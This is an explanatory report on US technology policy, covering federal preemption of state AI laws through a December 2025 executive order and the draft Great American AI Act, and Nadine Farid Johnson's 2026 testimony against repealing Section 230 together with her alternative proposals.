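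Congress left preemption out of the defense bill, but Trump signed his order on December 11, 2025. The draft had called for a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and the final order kept the task force. An order cannot cancel a state law by itself, so the task force has to persuade judges, for example by arguing that a law interferes too much with trade between states.

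In June 2026 two members of the House, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, released a draft of the Great American AI Act, which would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Route Fifty's *Worries mount about another state AI law preemption* (2026). MacKenzie's *Reps. Trahan, Obernolte Propose Bill to Preempt State AI Laws* reports that the preemption covers state laws that regulate models before companies deploy them, and that the bill also creates a federal framework. More than 200 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the preemption provision. Farid Johnson's November statement only partly applies to this bill, because she objected to preemption in place of federal rules, and the draft includes both. Her position on the bill would presumably depend on how strong the federal rules were.

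### Section 230

Farid Johnson made her fullest case for regulating technology companies on March 18, 2026, in testimony to the Senate Commerce Committee about Section 230. This 1996 law generally protects online services from liability for what their users post and for removing posts in good faith. It covers small forums and online encyclopedias as well as large platforms.

Critics say Section 230 lets large companies profit from harmful posts that their own algorithms promote. The Sunset Section 230 Act, from Senators Lindsey Graham and Dick Durbin, would repeal the law, according to Riverfront Times' *Section 230 Reform Centers AI, Censorship, Children’s Safety*.

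In *Written Testimony of Nadine Farid Johnson*, Farid Johnson (2026) argued that repealing Section 230 would not achieve its aim. The First Amendment protects most hateful or misleading speech, so platforms could continue to publish it. Defamation is not protected, and a platform cannot check whether millions of accusations are true, so it would delete accusations against anyone likely to sue, including true ones about officials and powerful companies.

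She added that companies are already liable for some harmful designs. In *Lemmon v. Snap*, parents sued over a Snapchat filter that displayed a user's speed and allegedly encouraged their sons to drive too fast. An appeals court let the case proceed because the claim was about the filter, not about anything users had posted.

Recommendation algorithms are the hard cases. Farid Johnson cited *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), in which the Supreme Court said that a platform exercises First Amendment rights when it decides which posts to show and in what order. But the Court expressly did not decide whether this protection covers feeds that respond only to users' behavior, the kind critics worry about most. If it doesn't, repealing or narrowing Section 230 could do more than she suggested, though her warning about defamation would still hold.

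As alternatives to repealing Section 230, she asked Congress for a safe harbor for researchers, limits on what data platforms may collect and sell, and interoperability, which would let people move to a competing service and stay in touch with their old contacts. The institute prefers that Congress impose these rules directly, because they would apply more widely, but Congress could also make Section 230's protection depend on following them.

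Under the second option, a platform that broke the privacy rules would lose its protection and so have a reason to delete true accusations, the same problem she raised in opposing repeal. Large companies would probably comply to avoid this, but a small forum might not be able to afford to. Her testimony suggests concentrating on the platforms that Section 230 has helped to grow so large, though it does not specify which platforms would qualify. She repeated her proposal in an op-ed in *The Hill* on April 1, 2026, again leaving Congress to choose between the two options.
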